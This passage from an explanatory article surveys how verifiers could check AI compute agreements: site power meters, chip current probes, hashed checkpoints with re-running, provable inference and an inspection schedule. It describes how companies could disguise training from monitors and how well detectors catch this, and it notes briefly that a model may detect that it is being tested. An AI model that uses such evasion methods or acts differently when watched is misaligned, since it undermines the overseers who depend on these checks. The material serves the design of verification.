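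That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hides at least 0.41, which would equal the work of about 6,600 accelerators at Jordi AI's site. If verifiers can also re-run the declared work and observe how the chips are operating, the limit falls to 0.059, or about 940 accelerators. Scaling from an older chip to a whole site is rough, but the gap between these figures shows how much other checks add to a meter. A meter is also much better at finding a hall full of undeclared machines than at finding undeclared work on declared ones.

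### Signs of training in the power supply

Some agreements might ban or pause training at a site but let it keep serving customers. Power readings can help verifiers tell the two apart. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls in the same cycle. Serving customers produces a more irregular pattern.

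Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter, which averages over many minutes, would miss the signal.

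They then tried eight ways of hiding training from the program. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it, and the strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the program still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, hiding training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

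These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. A battery large enough to smooth the site's demand would erase the signal, and operators already have ordinary reasons to smooth it.

Verifiers get a clearer signal by clamping a current probe around an accelerator's power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200, a more recent accelerator. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen.

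A classifier trained on other disguises still caught three of the four methods of disguised training at least 99% of the time. The hardest to detect was training that changes only a small part of the model and is mixed in with ordinary requests. The classifier caught it in 48% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

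Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current during permitted work and later raises an alarm when the current looks different. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 16,000 monitored accelerators would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour, so verifiers would have to watch a small sample or ignore short alarms.

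A company could also spoil the recording of permitted work. In Kimpson's trial, 90 seconds of training slipped into 28 minutes of recorded work kept the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The verifiers would have had no warning, because the monitor raised no alarm during permitted work and still raised one when they tested it with ordinary training. The recording session is much like a briefing, because the company prepares it and the inspectors judge everything else against it. The verifiers would do better to choose when to record and to repeat the recording on other machines.

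### The history of a training run

Inspectors who receive a finished model also need to know how the company made it. One way to check this is for the company to commit to its records before anyone asks for them. Each time it saves a version of the model, it sends the verifiers a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. If Jordi AI deposited a hash every day of a 90-day run, it couldn't later replace a dangerous version from day 50 with a harmless one unnoticed, because the hashes wouldn't match.

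A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been false from the start. To test this, verifiers can re-run part of the training. They could start from the version of the model saved on day 50, for example, apply the data and instructions the company declares for the next stretch, and check whether the result is close to the version the company saved at the end of that stretch. If one in ten of 1,000 stretches were false, re-running 20 chosen at random would give verifiers an 88% chance of including a false one and take 2% of the original computing.

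Repeating a training run won't reproduce the results exactly, because genuine runs with different random starting points produce different models. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore tests whether a result looks like one a genuine run would produce. Under its scheme, the developer posts the dataset, model design and training procedure before training starts, and a verifier later checks selected segments against hashed checkpoints. Starting from a checkpoint removes most of the randomness, but different computers still round numbers differently. In tests for *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), these errors were small and grew with the length of the re-run segment. *OVIG* (2026) allows for them with a tolerance set by experiment, because exact replay is hard to achieve in training systems built for speed.

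A tolerance leaves some room for cheating, as does the choice of data. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct records that pass the re-run even though it never did the training. Verifiers would need further tests to detect this, as well as trusted computers and the company's code and data. Re-running also covers only the runs the company has declared, so verifiers would need the power meters too.

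Accelerators could also sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code, data and model it used. A limited version of this already exists. If accelerators could guarantee that every piece of work had a certificate, verifiers would have a nearly complete history. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In one case they cite, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component from Intel. Replacing four million accelerators with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

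Network taps would work outside the chips, recording a random sample of the data that accelerators or servers exchange. Trusted computers would then compare the sample with the declared work. The company would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. Taps with access to all the traffic would require redesigned network hardware, some of which manufacturers build into the same package as the accelerator. Researchers still need to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

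### Which model runs, and how it behaves

A company could let inspectors test one model and serve customers with another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype, built by Anthropic and outside collaborators, that proves which model produced a particular reply. The company first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then produce a proof for a reply of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and a verifier can check the proof in 17 seconds without seeing the weights.

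In a test on a model with 400 billion weights, producing FlashProve proofs took about 72 times as much computing as answering normally. This rules out proving every reply, but if verifiers asked for proofs of one reply in 10,000, the computing needed to serve the model would rise by about 0.7%. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published method, its formal proof and the working code match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

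Even a perfect proof of a model's identity doesn't show how the model will behave. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this problem with inspections under a treaty on medium-range missiles. Inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of what it will do. Inspectors can run their own tests on computers they control, which prevents the company from choosing the questions, though a model may still detect that it is being tested.

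### What staff know

Training a leading model involves many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without including everyone who built the data centres. To hide a large training run, a company would have to keep many people quiet or restrict the work to a small group.

Under a protected reporting scheme, employees could confidentially read some of the claims their company made to the verifiers and report any that were false. Baker and colleagues also suggest regular in-person meetings, so that an employer can't cut off contact by blocking messages, along with anonymous channels and financial rewards. Inspectors could interview other employees about a narrow, agreed list of subjects and compare their answers. These methods need no new technology, but the agreement would have to guarantee private conversations, which the CWC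 doesn't.

Nobody knows how reliable reports from staff would be. A violator could choose a few loyal people and watch them closely. Companies also need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the research, so fewer people could report anything. Governments can fall back on their own intelligence services, as they have in nuclear inspections, but one government's tip may not convince the others.

### An inspection plan for the site

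The following plan assumes six inspectors, three working days and five days' notice at Jordi AI's site, which trains models and serves customers. It also assumes that the agreement allows permanent power meters and private interviews.

| When | What happens | What the company can influence |
|---|---|---|
| All year | Verifiers' meters record each power feed; the company deposits a hash of every saved model version | What it runs, but not the readings |
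| Before notice | The team studies satellite images, grid data, delivery records and a year of meter readings, then writes down its own estimate of the site's accelerators and computing | Almost nothing |
| Notice period | The team watches for sudden changes in power; the company must keep all logs | It can pause or move work, but may leave a trace |
| Day 1, first half hour | Safety instruction only | Safety rules |
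| Day 1, rest of the morning | Two inspectors check the meters, two count racks, and two open servers drawn by lot | When doors open |
| Day 1, afternoon | Briefing of up to 90 minutes; the team compares it with its own estimate | What it presents |
| Day 2 | The team follows up mismatches, starts re-running 20 stretches of training drawn by lot, and interviews 12 staff, half of them drawn by lot | The data and code it supplies |
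| Day 3 | Inspectors choose rooms, records and people that morning | How it shields secrets, if it offers another way to show compliance |

Unlike an OPCW team, the team at an AI site hears only the safety rules at the start. The company describes its work later, after the inspectors have counted the racks and written down an estimate. This order should protect them from the bias that Pike and colleagues found in auditors.

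The team draws the lots on the afternoon of day 1, after the briefing. The company has already deposited the hashes, so it can't change the model versions once it knows which ones the team has chosen. It could still prepare staff for interviews overnight, so the team should wait until the morning of day 2 to name the interviewees. Some re-runs may finish only after the inspectors have left.

Day 3 is a third of the visit, and the inspectors shouldn't use it to finish items from day 2. If the hall meters still show an unexplained 3.6 MW, they should open the rooms on that cable then. If everything matches, they should go to places nobody mentioned, such as storage areas and the hall next door. The agreement would have to give them the right to enter those places, even if another company owns the hall.

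### Secrecy, security and cost

AI companies could object that checks expose the secrets they are supposed to protect. *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks, argues that every additional assurance may reveal something valuable, and that limiting what inspectors see leaves uncertainty. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on a technical calculation. They didn't agree on a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

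Even a current probe could be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models. Their own classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000. Verifiers could therefore use a slow probe, or a meter for the whole site, which needs only two readings a second. Either should reveal much less, although nobody has shown exactly how much.

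Re-running training is harder to reconcile with secrecy because the verifiers have to run the company's code and data on their own computers. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides secure. The verifiers would supply and operate the machines, while the company would guard the building and control what leaves it. If the verifiers need only a pass or a fail, very little information has to leave. Building such a facility for rival governments would be difficult, but the company wouldn't have to hand over a copy of its model.

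Security staff would also worry that a tap or sensor might hide a function for theft or sabotage. Both sides could agree on one simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet, and dismantle a random sample to look for changes. These safeguards are more practical for a power meter than for a network tap, which reads the company's data directly. A company could reasonably accept the meters first and refuse taps until independent experts had tried to hack them.

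The cost depends mostly on how many devices the verifiers install. Precise monitoring might need a sensor or a tap for every accelerator, or millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. At 32 accelerators per rack, Jordi AI's site would need 500 sensors instead of 16,000. Existing accelerators could stay in place, whereas a scheme that relied on new security features inside the chips would require replacing them.

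*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, responds to the broader complaint from critics of a proposed US–China deal that registering and inspecting chips would create a surveillance state. It compares chips with controlled medicines, which remain cheap even though the American factories and pharmacies that handle them already register with the government and accept inspections. The post includes a guess, without a calculation, that chip regulation would raise prices by a few per cent.

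The comparison works for registration and inspections. It works less well for the proposal's software that would let either China or the United States halt the chips, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Companies object much more strongly to that software than to a meter on the power feed. Verifiers can measure what a machine uses without being able to stop it, and Baker and colleagues describe a licensing system that would let them see which chips are active but not switch them off.
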